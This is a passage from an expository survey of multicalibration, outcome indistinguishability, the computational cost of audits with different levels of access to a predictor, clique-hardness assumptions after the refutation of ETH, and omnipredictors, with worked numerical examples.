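For a rich class, multicalibration need not take noticeably more data than agnostic learning. Once d exceeds 1/ε, the term d/ε² dominates, and agnostic learning also needs that many examples. Requiring fast computation can increase the amount of data needed. Okoroafor proves that when d lies between about 1/ε and a polynomial in 1/ε, every learner that makes only polynomially many ERM calls needs about d/ε³ examples. The classes in the proof have hidden parameters that the learner can discover only through ERM calls, so a learner with an explicit description of its class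 might do better. Swap multicalibration, which picks the worst group separately at each predicted value, requires d/ε³ examples even with unlimited computation.

Checking whether a given predictor is multicalibrated can take more computation than training one that is. For a predictor with m values, the method Okoroafor gives for estimating the ordinary multicalibration error uses about (d + m)/ε² examples but makes 2^m ERM calls, one for each pattern of signs. Even approximating this error can be NP-hard, so a regulator may be unable to compute it for a given predictor even where a company could efficiently train a multicalibrated one. The regulator could still estimate the stricter swap error, for which 2m ERM calls and about md/ε² examples are enough.

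### Predictions made one at a time

So far the examples have been independent draws from one distribution. In online prediction, there are T rounds. In each round, the forecaster sees a record, announces a probability, and then sees the outcome. The outcomes may arise in any way, and an adversary may choose them in response to earlier forecasts. Errors add up over the rounds, so a total error of T^(2/3) means an average error of T^(−1/3) per round, which falls to ε after 1/ε³ rounds.

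Known algorithms achieve a total multicalibration error of about T^(2/3) over T rounds. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. In its hard case, the records are about T^(1/3) evenly spaced numbers between 1/4 and 3/4, which appear in rotation, and each number is the true probability of the outcome in its round. A forecaster who announces these true probabilities still accumulates error through chance. With a million rounds, there are 100 numbers with 10,000 rounds each. The number of times the outcome occurs in 10,000 rounds typically differs from its expected value by an amount of order 100, so the absolute errors for the 100 numbers sum to order 10,000, which is T^(2/3).

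A forecaster could try to shift its forecasts away from the true probabilities so that past errors cancel. This helps for ordinary calibration, where one algorithm's total error grows slightly more slowly than T^(2/3), though the known lower bound is only about T^0.544. The proof for multicalibration rules out this strategy by using three groups, whose membership depends on the forecast as well as the record. The groups contain the rounds with forecasts clearly above the true probability, clearly below it, and close to it. Shifting the forecasts produces a systematic error in one of the first two groups, while forecasts close to the true probability accumulate noise in the third.

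If groups may depend only on the record, a fixed number of them cannot make the problem harder than ordinary calibration, because one can run a separate forecaster for each combination of memberships. If the number of groups grows like (log T)³, the T^(2/3) bound applies again. Multicalibration then takes about 1/ε³ observations both online and with independent examples. Ordinary calibration is harder online than with independent examples, because 1/ε² rounds are not enough online.

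Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, nevertheless give an online algorithm whose error over T rounds grows only like √T, so an average error of ε takes about 1/ε² rounds. In each round, the algorithm announces a probability distribution over outcomes, which may have many categories or be vectors, such as the rainfall in all 50 American states. The error is the gap between a test's total on the real outcomes and its expected total on outcomes drawn from the announced distributions. Growth like √T is the best one can hope for, because chance alone would produce a gap of that size for a typical test even if the announced distributions were correct.

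The two results measure different errors. Farina and Perdomo point out that theirs, unlike the ECE, does not sum absolute errors over a grid of predicted values. Their bound for a test is also proportional to the test's norm, which measures its size in the function space the tests come from. The ECE for m intervals of predictions is the largest error over tests that choose a sign for each interval. In the natural space for such tests, each has norm √m, so the bound becomes √(mT). Rounding the predictions within intervals adds at most T/m to the error. For T = 1,000,000 rounds and m = 100 intervals, both terms are 10,000, which is again T^(2/3).

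## Outcome indistinguishability and what the tester may see

A predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI) if no test in a given class can tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated with its predictions. This is the counterpart, for a fixed predictor, of Farina and Perdomo's comparison of real outcomes with outcomes drawn from the forecasts. How strict OI is depends on what information the tests receive about the predictor. If they receive none, OI amounts to multiaccuracy. If they receive the prediction for the person whose outcome is being tested, it amounts to multicalibration. OI is much stricter if the tests can also query the predictor about other people, and the predictor may then have to do computations that none of the tests could do alone.

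### An idea from cryptography

Cryptographers often need long random strings but have only a short random key. A pseudorandom generator stretches a key of, for example, 128 bits into a million bits. It can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings, so its output is far from truly random, but this matters only if someone can detect the difference. A distinguisher, or test, is an algorithm that reads a string and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the gap between the probability that it outputs 1 on generated strings and the probability that it outputs 1 on random strings. If every efficient test has a negligible advantage, the two kinds of string are computationally indistinguishable, and efficient programs that need random bits can safely use generated ones.

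Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, apply this idea to predictions. Draw an individual x from the population. A test A receives x together with either the real outcome y or a simulated outcome ỹ, which is 1 with probability p(x). The predictor p is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests, with error ε, if

|Pr[A(x, y; p) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε for every A in the class.

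The p after the semicolon stands for the test's access to the predictor, whatever form that takes. In his comments on *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Oded Goldreich explains that without access to p, OI is a special case of the standard notion of indistinguishability, in which both sources produce pairs with the same distribution of x. Access to p goes beyond the standard notion because it gives the test extra information about one of the two sources.

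The true probabilities p* always satisfy the definition, but very different predictors can satisfy it too. Suppose half of the population will certainly have the outcome and the other half certainly won't, and no efficient algorithm can tell from the records who belongs to which half. Predicting 1/2 for everyone is then OI for all efficient tests, even though it is off by 1/2 for each person. Here a simple random process imitates a deterministic one that may be very complicated, which is the reverse of a pseudorandom generator, where a simple deterministic process imitates randomness.

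Dwork and colleagues consider requiring that no test can tell p from p* when given a real outcome together with either p(x) or p*(x), but they reject this definition as too strong. One such test outputs 1 with probability equal to the squared loss (q − y)², where q is the probability it receives and y is the outcome. It outputs 1 at rate L(p) when given p(x) and at rate L(p*) when given p*(x), and these rates differ by exactly E[(p(x) − p*(x))²]. This test alone would therefore rule out every predictor that is not close to p*.

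The definition also makes sense when outcomes are not binary. Goldreich notes that for outcomes of ℓ bits, the prediction for each person becomes a list of 2^ℓ − 1 probabilities, or 1,023 for ten bits. In 2022, Dwork and the same co-authors developed versions for large and continuous ranges of outcomes, including some in which the predictor specifies only part of the distribution.

### A medical board with four kinds of access

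Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for estimating patients' chances of surviving five years under some treatment. The board receives patient files with either actual or simulated outcomes and tries to tell which kind it has. They distinguish four levels of access:

- No access: the board has only the files and the outcomes.
- Sample access: it also has the program's prediction for each patient in the files.
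- Oracle access: it can ask the program for predictions about any other patient, including an invented one, such as the same patient ten years younger.
- Code access: it can read the program itself, and therefore also run it.

The earlier example with groups S and T, 200 people each, shows how the two lowest levels differ. A board without access to the predictions can count how many of the 400 people are in S and have the outcome. The count is 100 with real outcomes and also averages 100 with simulated ones. If the board also sees the predictions, it can count only members of S with a prediction of 0.2. The count is then 40 with real outcomes and averages 20 with simulated ones, so the advantage is 20/400 = 0.05.

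The definition gives a test only one file, but a real board would look at many. Suppose the board has 100 files, and someone replaces their real outcomes with simulated ones, one file at a time. Each replacement changes the probability that the board outputs 1 by at most ε, provided the class contains the tests that fix the other 99 files. The board's advantage in telling real outcomes from simulated ones is therefore at most 100ε. To keep this bound at 0.1, the predictor needs an ε of 0.001.

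### From groups to tests and back

At the lowest level, OI and multiaccuracy are two descriptions of the same condition. To turn a group S into a test, let the test answer 1 when x is in S and y = 1. With c as the membership function of S, it answers 1 with probability E[c(x)y] on real outcomes and E[c(x)p(x)] on simulated ones. Its advantage is therefore

|E[c(x)(y − p(x))]|,

which is the multiaccuracy error of S. Dwork and colleagues measure group errors conditional on membership, so they divide the advantage by the group's share γ.

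Conversely, every test without access to the predictor yields two groups. Run the test A on x with each possible outcome. Let S₁ contain the people for whom A(x, 1) = 1, and S₀ the people for whom A(x, 0) = 1. Changing the outcome from 0 to 1 changes the answer by A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), so the advantage of A is

|E[(A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))(y − p(x))]|.

This is the difference between the signed errors on S₁ and S₀, because people for whom the test gives the same answer whatever the outcome contribute nothing. The difference is at most the sum of the errors' absolute values, so if p is multiaccurate with error τ on all these groups, it is OI with error 2τ.

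The factor of 2 is necessary in the worst case. In the sepsis example, everyone has a prediction of 0.5, but the rate is 0.8 among women and 0.2 among men. Suppose the test outputs 1 for a woman with sepsis and for a man without it. S₁ is the group of women and S₀ the group of men, and each has a weighted error of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The test outputs 1 for 80 percent of real outcomes and 50 percent of simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.3, the sum of the two groups' errors.

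Both translations preserve efficiency. Deciding whether someone belongs to S₁ takes one run of the test, and running the test for a group takes one membership check. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) also allows randomized tests. A(x, 1) and A(x, 0) are then probabilities, and their difference is a weight between −1 and 1.

### Adding the prediction

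A test that receives p(x) can select the members of S with a particular prediction v. If it outputs 1 when such a person has the outcome, its advantage is |E[c(x) · 1{p(x) = v} · (y − v)]|, which is one term of the multicalibration error. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat multicalibration as multiaccuracy on smaller groups, each consisting of the members of some S who share a prediction.

A single test can also capture the whole sum over v. It outputs 1 for members of S who have the outcome at values where the prediction is too low, or who lack it at values where the prediction is too high, and 0 for everyone else. In the example, it outputs 1 for people in S who have the outcome despite a prediction of 0.2 or lack it despite a prediction of 0.8. That is 40 + 40 = 80 people with real outcomes and, on average, 20 + 20 = 40 with simulated ones. The advantage is 40/400 = 0.1, which equals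 the multicalibration error of S. The class needs one such test for every way of labelling the values as too low or too high.

The converse works as before, except that a test now yields two groups for each predicted value, and these groups may vary with the value. Adding up the errors on these groups shows that the advantage is at most twice the swap multicalibration error on a class that contains all the groups. So tests that receive predictions correspond to multicalibration, with some loss in the tolerance.

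Calibrated multiaccuracy lies between these levels. It corresponds to tests that receive the record and the outcome, together with tests that receive only the prediction and the outcome. This combination underlies loss OI, a variant whose tests are built from loss functions.

The forecasting literature uses tests that a good forecaster is supposed to pass. Distinguishers are more general, because OI requires only that a distinguisher output 1 about as often on simulated outcomes as on real ones. For example, a distinguisher that receives many people's records might estimate the outcome rates of two groups and output 0 with a probability equal to the gap between them. If the real rates differ, a predictor that equalizes them violates OI, because the distinguisher outputs 1 more often on simulated outcomes than on real ones. But if a distinguisher receives only one person's record, outcome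 and prediction, the equivalence with multicalibration shows that a suitable list of calibration checks would detect anything the distinguisher can.

### Tests that query an unfinished predictor

With oracle or code access, the tests depend on the predictor they are testing. Dwork and colleagues keep this from making the construction circular by letting the tests query the current version of the predictor in each round.

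An algorithm can build an OI predictor by starting with p(x) = 1/2 for everyone and repeatedly looking for a test with an advantage above ε. If there is none, the current predictor is OI and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it runs the test on each x with both outcomes and sets c(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), with the sign reversed if the predictions were too high in this direction. The average of c(x)(y − p(x)) then exceeds ε, so adding εc(x) to the predictions lowers the squared loss by more than ε², as with the rules that a weak agnostic learner returns. The algorithm therefore stops after fewer than 1/ε² updates. After an update, a test that previously had no advantage above ε may gain one, because its queries now return different answers, but the bound still holds because every update lowers the loss.

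The same limit applies when a hospital adds a new blood test to its records halfway through. Tests that use the new entry may expose errors in a predictor that passed the earlier tests, but the construction can continue from that predictor, and every further update lowers the same loss.

The number of updates has the same limit at every level of access, but the size of the final predictor differs enormously. When the tester has no access to the predictor, each update adds two runs of a test, so if the tests are circuits of size s, the predictor has size O(s/ε²). The bound is the same for sample access, because when the predictor runs the test from a given update, it has already computed the earlier prediction for x that the test needs as input.

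A test with oracle access may query the predictions for q other people. The updated predictor must contain a copy of the old one for each query, and each of those copies contains q copies of the version before it. After t updates the size is about s·q^t, which gives the general bound s·q^O(1/ε²). With ten queries, three updates produce about 1,000 copies of the first version. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, there can be up to 100 updates, so the size can grow by a factor of about 10^100, compared with 100 for sample access. A program could store each version only once, but would still have to run that version for every query.

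With code access, the tests can grow because their input includes the predictor's description. A test that is efficient relative to its input may have size (d + n)^k, where d is the length of a record, n is the length of the description and k is a fixed number. The next predictor contains such a test, so each update can raise the description's length to the power k. For k = 2, a description of length 1,000 grows to about a million, then 10^12, then 10^24. The exponent grows exponentially with the number of updates, and the final size is doubly exponential in 1/ε².

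| Access | What the test receives besides x and y | Related guarantee | Predictor size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Multiaccuracy | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample | p(x) | Multicalibration | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle | Answers to q queries | – | s·q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code | The program for p | – | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

None of these bounds depends on how complicated p* is.

### A chain of harder and harder functions

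Dwork and colleagues show that no construction can in general avoid the growth at the higher levels, if certain computational problems are as hard as they appear. Their main example is counting k-cliques, which are sets of k points in a network that are all linked to one another. Trying every set of k among n points takes about n^k steps.

The population consists of networks and is divided into parts. In the first part the outcome depends on the number of 3-cliques, or triangles, in the next on the number of 4-cliques, and so on up to k. Counting cliques directly takes much more computation from each part to the next. Someone who can ask for the number of (j − 1)-cliques, however, can count j-cliques with little computation. For each point, they ask how many (j − 1)-cliques its neighbours form among themselves. Each of these forms a j-clique with the point. Adding the answers over all n points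 counts every j-clique j times, so dividing by j gives the right number. For example, among four people who all know each other, each person's three acquaintances have three links between them, so there are 4 × 3/3 = 4 triangles.

Each part has its own test. The test for triangles counts them directly and outputs 1 if the outcome is correct. The test for 4-cliques queries the predictor about triangles in n smaller networks, combines the answers and checks the outcome against the result. Each later test uses the predictor's answers for the previous part in the same way. No test takes more than about n³ steps, however large the cliques are. Real outcomes always pass these checks, so an OI predictor's simulated outcomes must nearly always pass them too. If the predictor is right about triangles, the next test forces it to be right about 4-cliques, and so on up to k-cliques. The predictor must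 therefore be able to count k-cliques, although each test does only a small part of the computation.

The full proof must handle the errors that OI tolerates. With ε = 1/(100k) and at most k equally likely parts, the predictor may give an average probability of up to 1 percent to the wrong outcome in each part. Rounding its predictions to 0 or 1 then gives the wrong answer for at most 2 percent of the networks, but a test that makes n queries could query exactly those networks. Dwork and colleagues therefore use a method by Goldreich and Rothblum that recovers the count for any network from the counts for a few random ones, on which the predictor is mostly right. Because an outcome is a single bit, they also replace the count, which is a large number, with a bit derived from it that is as hard to compute as the count itself.

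The theorem assumes that for some α > 0, no randomized algorithm counts k-cliques in substantially less than n^(αk) steps. Under this assumption, no predictor that runs much faster than n^(αk) can be OI on this population with ε = 1/(100k). In terms of ε, the required time is n^Ω(1/ε), while the general construction takes n^O(1/ε²). These bounds differ, but both exponents grow without limit as ε shrinks. In earlier work on indistinguishability, the complexity of an imitation was usually polynomial in the complexity of the tests and in 1/ε.

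Another theorem in the same paper needs only the milder assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE. BPP contains the problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. If the two classes differ, there is a population with polynomially many efficient tests for which no polynomial-time predictor is OI. This conclusion is weaker because it concerns an ε that shrinks as records get longer, and because generating the population may take exponential time, whereas the clique population is easy to generate.

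### After the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Much of the confidence in the hardness of cliques came from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some fixed c > 0. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of conditions on three variables each has a solution. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), notes that ETH would have implied that no algorithm can find a k-clique in time f(k)·n^o(k) for any function f. Counting cliques is at least as hard as finding one.

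In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted ETH with algorithms that solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n). ETH rules out this running time because log log n/√log n tends to 0 as n grows. The ratio shrinks very slowly, and for a million variables it is still about 0.97 (with logarithms to base 2), before any constant factor.

As Fortnow points out, the implications of a false hypothesis need not be false. The proof of the OI theorem does not use ETH. It shows that an efficient OI predictor for the clique population would yield an algorithm that counts cliques in nearly the same time, whatever that time is. The refutation has removed a reason to believe that this time is at least n^(αk). It does not affect the equivalences with multiaccuracy and multicalibration or the four constructions, because none of them relies on a hardness assumption.

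To break the clique assumption, an algorithm would need an exponent that grows more slowly than k, such as √k. Naming k points out of n takes k·log₂ n bits, so an algorithm that is subexponential in this number would run in time 2^o(k log n) = n^o(k). The new algorithms cannot be applied directly because they handle conditions of a fixed length, while a condition such as "these two points have no link, so do not choose both" involves about 2·log₂ n of the bits. Breaking long conditions into short ones adds too many variables. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes this obstacle for a related problem, in which the points form a k × k grid and the clique must contain one point from each row.

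Other assumptions can partly replace ETH. According to Molter, Szeider has proposed assuming that no algorithm for the grid problem improves the order of the exponent over trying all k^k choices. This would again rule out finding cliques in time f(k)·n^o(k). Molter's own assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], is weaker. It excludes only running times f(k)·n^c with a fixed exponent c, so it allows n^√k. But even if clique counting took only n^√k time, the time needed for an OI predictor would outgrow every fixed polynomial as ε shrinks. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many other lower bounds still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms do not contradict.

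Clique algorithms became faster in the same autumn, but the exponent in their running time is still a fixed fraction of k, so they don't break the assumption. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) gives the time for finding k-cliques by fast matrix multiplication as n^(ωk/3), for k divisible by 3, where ω is the exponent for multiplying matrices. In October, OpenAI lowered the upper bound on ω to 9/4, which reduced the time from about n^(0.79k) to n^(0.75k). Fischer's own algorithm counts cliques in networks whose links join three or more points, where no method had beaten exhaustive search by a polynomial factor. Its exponent is also a fixed fraction of k.

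*Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^5.97) time and O(log n) space* (2026) saves memory rather than time, since matrix multiplication needs only n^4.5 steps for 6-cliques. It cites a work titled *The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good*. The k-Clique hypothesis is that the exponent ωk/3 is the best possible. This is stronger than the OI theorem needs, so disproving it could still leave some smaller α that works. On 3 December 2026, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* that nobody knows how to find a large clique significantly faster than by trying all groups. The theorem's assumption thus remains plausible, but there is less evidence for it than when Dwork and colleagues adopted it.

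Switching to the alternatives that Dwork and colleagues suggest, variants of k-SUM and k-orthogonal-vectors, would not restore the lost support. 3SUM asks whether three of n given integers add up to zero. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reports an algorithm that solves it in O(n^1.9992) steps, just below the n² that researchers had thought necessary. The case for the hardness of orthogonal vectors rested on a stronger version of ETH, which fell along with ETH.

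BPP ≠ PSPACE is a safer assumption. It fails only if randomized algorithms can solve every problem in PSPACE, which includes all of NP, in polynomial time. The new 3-SAT algorithms are far from polynomial, and Fortnow notes that they don't improve on existing algorithms for problems such as Subset Sum or the travelling salesman. The weaker of the two lower bounds on OI, which assumes BPP ≠ PSPACE, is therefore as well supported as before.

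### What the theorem says about auditors

Dwork and colleagues argue from the lower bound on clique counting that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in American courts, should at least be able to query the algorithm instead of seeing only its past predictions. They regard the bound as the first scientific basis for this demand.

For any class of sample-access tests of size s, some predictor of size O(s/ε²) passes all of them. On the clique population, however, every predictor too fast to count k-cliques fails some test that queries it, even though that test runs in about n³ steps. So some predictors that need little computation have errors that an auditor with a given limited amount of computing power can find by querying them but not from their past predictions.

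The limit on computing power is essential, because an auditor with enough time to count k-cliques could find the same errors from ordinary samples. In the proof, the auditor checks the predictor on a harder network by querying it about easier ones. In this example, the queries save computation but give the auditor no additional information about real outcomes.

The theorem also requires the predictor to do more work than the tests only when ε is small. The tests take about n³ steps. If counting cliques really takes n^(0.75k) steps, the predictor needs more steps than the tests only once k reaches 5, where ε = 0.002. If counting takes fewer steps, ε must be even smaller. For a typical test whose answers are about evenly split, an auditor would need roughly 250,000 files for a difference of 0.002 to reach two standard errors.

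It is unclear whether anything like the clique population occurs in practice. The proof needs layers of cases, where correct answers to easy cases help to check hard ones. Dwork and colleagues show that such a population exists, but give no evidence that loan repayment or reoffending has this structure. The theorem refutes the claim that past predictions are always enough for an auditor, but a court can't use it to work out how much an audit of its own risk score would lose without queries.

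An auditor may also want queries for simpler reasons, such as checking whether a score changes when only the applicant's postcode changes. Past predictions may not contain the answer, and seeing this requires no assumption about cliques. OI does not address this check, which compares predictions with one another rather than with outcomes. But queries alone would not have exposed the hospital score that predicted costs instead of health. An auditor who tested it only against costs could have found its predictions accurate at every level of access.

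Both lower bounds already apply to oracle access, so they give no separate reason to disclose the code. Reading the code also wouldn't guarantee that an auditor finds every error. For any fixed class of efficient tests that may read the program, the construction yields a predictor that passes every test within the tolerance ε but may still make predictions far from the true probabilities.

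## What guarantees on groups imply about loss

A predictor can pass every test in a class and still be far from the true probabilities, but acting on its predictions may add little loss. If the predictor is calibrated and multiaccurate on C, thresholding it at 1/2 gives a rule about as good as the best one in C, which is the agnostic guarantee. Multicalibration extends this guarantee to a large family of loss functions at once. The converse is much weaker, since a predictor can match the best rule in C under every loss in such a family even when its average prediction is off by 25 percentage points.

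### From calibrated multiaccuracy to agnostic learning

Let h be the rule that outputs +1 when p(x) ≥ 1/2 and −1 otherwise. The earlier proof that multicalibration is computationally hard turned a predictor into a learner. The argument for that conversion has two independent halves, which Casacuberta and colleagues prove as separate lemmas in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*.

If p is calibrated, with an ECE of at most τ, then

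correlation of h ≥ E[|2p(x) − 1|] − 2τ.

The first term on the right is twice the average distance of the predictions from 1/2, so calibration turns this distance into correlation. Multiaccuracy forces the predictions to have it. If p is multiaccurate with error τ, then for every rule c in C, with values between −1 and 1,

E[|2p(x) − 1|] ≥ correlation of c − 2τ.

A rule that correlates with the outcomes is evidence that they are not all coin tosses, and the predictions must reflect this. Putting the two inequalities together,

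correlation of h ≥ correlation of c − 4τ for every c in C.

For rules that answer only +1 or −1, the 0-1 loss of h is therefore at most 2τ above the lowest in C. With τ = 0.01, the error rate of h is at most 2 percentage points higher than that of the best rule in C. The bound is looser if τ limits the errors on groups, whose membership functions c take the values 0 and 1. The rule that answers +1 for members and −1 for everyone else is then 2c − 1. Its multiaccuracy error can reach 3τ, so the excess loss of h can reach 4τ.

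The agnostic guarantee does not require multicalibration, as the example with groups S and T shows. The predictor gave 0.8 to people with a savings account and 0.2 to everyone else. It is calibrated, and it is multiaccurate on S, on T and on the account holders. The average of |2p(x) − 1| is 0.6. The rule h predicts yes only for account holders and is right for 80 percent of people, so its correlation is also 0.6. No yes-or-no rule based on just one of these groups does better. Yet the predictor is not multicalibrated, because within S and within T it is off by 0.2 at both values.

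### Why neither half is enough

Predicting 0.5 for all 400 people in this example is perfectly calibrated. But a user who sees only this prediction must treat everyone alike, so their rule has correlation 0, while the account rule has 0.6. The first inequality still holds, but it guarantees nothing because every prediction is exactly 0.5.

Multiaccuracy without calibration can fail just as badly. Suppose each record is three random bits, the outcome is their majority, and C contains all rules that use only the first two bits. The predictor in the table flips the third bit and then takes the majority.

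| Record | Outcome | Prediction | First bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flipping the third bit exchanges two equally likely records to which every rule in C gives the same value, so the predictor is multiaccurate with no error. The outcome occurs in two of the four records with prediction 1 and two of the four with prediction 0, so any function of the predictions has correlation 0 with the outcomes. But the rule that copies the first bit is right for six of the eight records and has a correlation of 1/2.

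The last three columns are strings of eight bits. The Hamming distance between two strings is the number of places in which they differ. The outcomes and the predictions differ in four places, as two unrelated strings typically would, and the first-bit column is halfway between them, differing from each in two places. Multiaccuracy requires the predictions to be as close to the first-bit rule as the outcomes are, but it allows them to differ from the rule in different places than the outcomes do.

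Recalibrating the predictor would replace both of its values with 1/2. The resulting constant is calibrated but no longer multiaccurate, since the first-bit rule correlates with the outcomes but not with a constant. This example therefore shows that neither condition implies the other.

The picture also explains why a correlation of 1/2 is the threshold. A yes-or-no rule with correlation α is wrong for a fraction (1 − α)/2 of the population. If all predictions are 0 or 1, multiaccuracy makes them disagree with the rule on the same fraction. So predictions and outcomes disagree on at most 1 − α of the population, and their correlation is at least 2α − 1, which is 0 when α = 1/2. With α = 0.8, the rule is wrong for 10 percent and the predictions differ from the rule on 10 percent, so the predictions are wrong for at most 20 percent and their correlation with outcomes is at least 0.6.

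Casacuberta and colleagues prove the same bound for predictions anywhere between 0 and 1. Write a for 2p*(x) − 1 and b for 2p(x) − 1. Both lie between −1 and 1, so (1 − a)(1 − b) and (1 + a)(1 + b) cannot be negative, which means that |a + b| ≤ 1 + ab. For any rule c with values in the same range,

c(x)·a + c(x)·b ≤ 1 + ab.

The first term averages to α, the correlation of c with the outcomes. The second averages to at least α − 2τ, by multiaccuracy. Rearranging gives E[ab] ≥ 2α − 1 − 2τ, where E[ab] is the correlation of 2p(x) − 1 with the outcomes. So when some rule in C is nearly perfect, multiaccuracy is enough to make the predictor nearly perfect too.

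The same failure occurs with functions other than majority. Let f be a rule in C that answers +1 for half of the population and −1 for the rest, and let g be a function with values +1 and −1 that looks random to every rule in C. Suppose that the true probability is (2 + f + g)/4 and the prediction is (2 + f − g)/4. They differ by g/2, which has almost no correlation with any rule in C, so the predictor is multiaccurate up to a tiny error. But the true probability is 1/2 wherever the prediction is 0 or 1, and it is 0 or 1 equally often wherever the prediction is 1/2. The predictions are therefore useless, although f has a correlation of about 1/2 with the outcome. Such a g exists for every class of efficiently computable rules if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, as most of cryptography assumes.

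### One predictor for several decisions

The 0-1 loss treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, but for most decisions they aren't. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who may have an infectious disease. Whether they should go for a stroll and whether they should work in a nursing home are different questions, though both depend on the probability that they are infected.

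Suppose that for the stroll, letting an infected person out is as bad as keeping a healthy one in. The person should then stay in if the probability of infection, v, is at least 1/2. For the nursing home, suppose that admitting an infected worker is 19 times as bad as sending a healthy one home. Sending the worker home is then the better choice if 19v ≥ 1 − v, or v ≥ 0.05. Someone with a prediction of 0.2 may go for a walk but not to work. A classifier trained for the first decision would output only "not infected" for this person, which is not enough information to make the second decision.

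In general, a user chooses an action t and suffers a loss ℓ(y, t) that depends on the outcome. Write k_ℓ(v) for the action that would be best if the probability were v, meaning that it minimizes

v·ℓ(1, t) + (1 − v)·ℓ(0, t).

For squared loss, k_ℓ(v) is v itself. For absolute loss |y − t|, it is 1 when v ≥ 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Computing k_ℓ takes no data. An omnipredictor for a class C and a family of losses is a single predictor p such that, for every ℓ in the family,

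E[ℓ(y, k_ℓ(p(x)))] ≤ min over c in C of E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε.

The best rule on the right may differ from loss to loss, while p stays the same. The true probabilities p* satisfy this for every class and every family, since k_ℓ(p*(x)) is the best possible action for each record.

An omnipredictor usually cannot be a member of C. Gopalan and colleagues describe a population with two features, x₁ and x₂, between 0.1 and 1, where the true probability is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The right decision is yes when x₁ ≥ x₂ at a cut-off of 1/2, and when x₁ ≥ 4x₂ at a cut-off of 0.8. These boundaries are lines with different slopes, so no single linear score ranks people correctly for both decisions. Recalibrating a linear score does not help, because people with the same score still receive the same prediction.

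Ordinary calibration already gives every user two benefits, whatever the loss, which Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) call "no surprises" and "no regrets" in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. "No surprises" means that a user who acts on the predictions as if they were true suffers, on average, exactly the loss that the predictions imply. "No regrets" means that no other way of using the same predictions would have been better on average. But "no regrets" covers only strategies that depend on p(x) alone. In the savings-account example, the constant prediction 0.5 satisfies it, even though a user could have done much better by looking at the records. Omniprediction also compares the user with rules that use x.

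### Why multicalibration is enough

The main theorem of *Omnipredictors* is that a predictor multicalibrated on C is an omnipredictor for all convex loss functions that do not change too abruptly. A loss is convex if the loss of an average action is never more than the average loss of the actions. Squared, absolute and logistic loss are convex. The rules in C may take any real values here, and each rule c replaces a group in the otherwise unchanged definition of multicalibration.

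The proof proceeds one predicted value v at a time. Suppose multicalibration holds exactly and C contains the constant rules. Among people with the prediction v, a fraction v have the outcome, and c(x) is uncorrelated with y. Therefore c(x) has the same average, m, among those with the outcome as among those without it.

Now consider replacing the various actions c(x) by the single action m. By convexity, this cannot raise the average loss of the people with the outcome, and it cannot raise that of the people without it either. The loss of c among people with the prediction v is therefore at least

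v·ℓ(1, m) + (1 − v)·ℓ(0, m),

and k_ℓ(v) is by definition at least as good an action as m. The user who follows the predictions thus does at least as well as c at every predicted value, for every convex loss. The predictor needs no information about ℓ, since the loss enters only at the last step.

Suppose half of the people with prediction 0.5 have the outcome, and c(x) averages 0.7 among those who have it and 0.3 among those who don't. The covariance between c(x) and y in this group is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, which violates multicalibration's requirement that it be close to 0. Since c partly separates the two outcomes, someone who uses c may do better than someone who treats all these people alike.

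With approximate multicalibration, m differs slightly between the two outcomes. If the covariances average at most α in absolute value, and the loss changes by at most B times any change in the action, the excess loss is at most 2αB. (Losses such as the exponential loss, whose minimum lies at infinity, add another small term.) For α = 0.01, the bound is 0.02 for absolute loss, where B = 1, and 0.04 for squared loss, where B = 2 for actions between 0 and 1. The predictor also competes with weighted sums of rules from C, with an error that grows in proportion to the total weight. A predictor multicalibrated on small decision trees can thus compete with many trees added together.

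The theorem does not extend to all losses or to much richer classes. Suppose half of a population has the outcome, and C contains the constants and one other rule, c. This rule gives 1/4 to everyone with the outcome and either 0 or 1/2, equally often, to everyone without it. Since c averages 1/4 in both groups, predicting 1/2 for everyone is multicalibrated on C. But the yes-or-no rule "c(x) ≥ 1/4" is right for three quarters of the population, while the constant prediction is right for only half. Gopalan and colleagues prove that multicalibration on C does not in general give omniprediction for such thresholds of rules in C.

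Convexity matters for a similar reason. Let the loss be |4t − 1| for people with the outcome and 1 − |4t − 1| for people without it, with actions t between 0 and 1/2. The rule c then has no loss. Someone who predicts 1/2 for everyone must choose one action for the whole population, and every action has an average loss of 1/2. Replacing c(x) by its average discards the information that made c useful, and with this non-convex loss, that raises the average loss from 0 to 1/2.

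### Omnipredictors that are wrong on average

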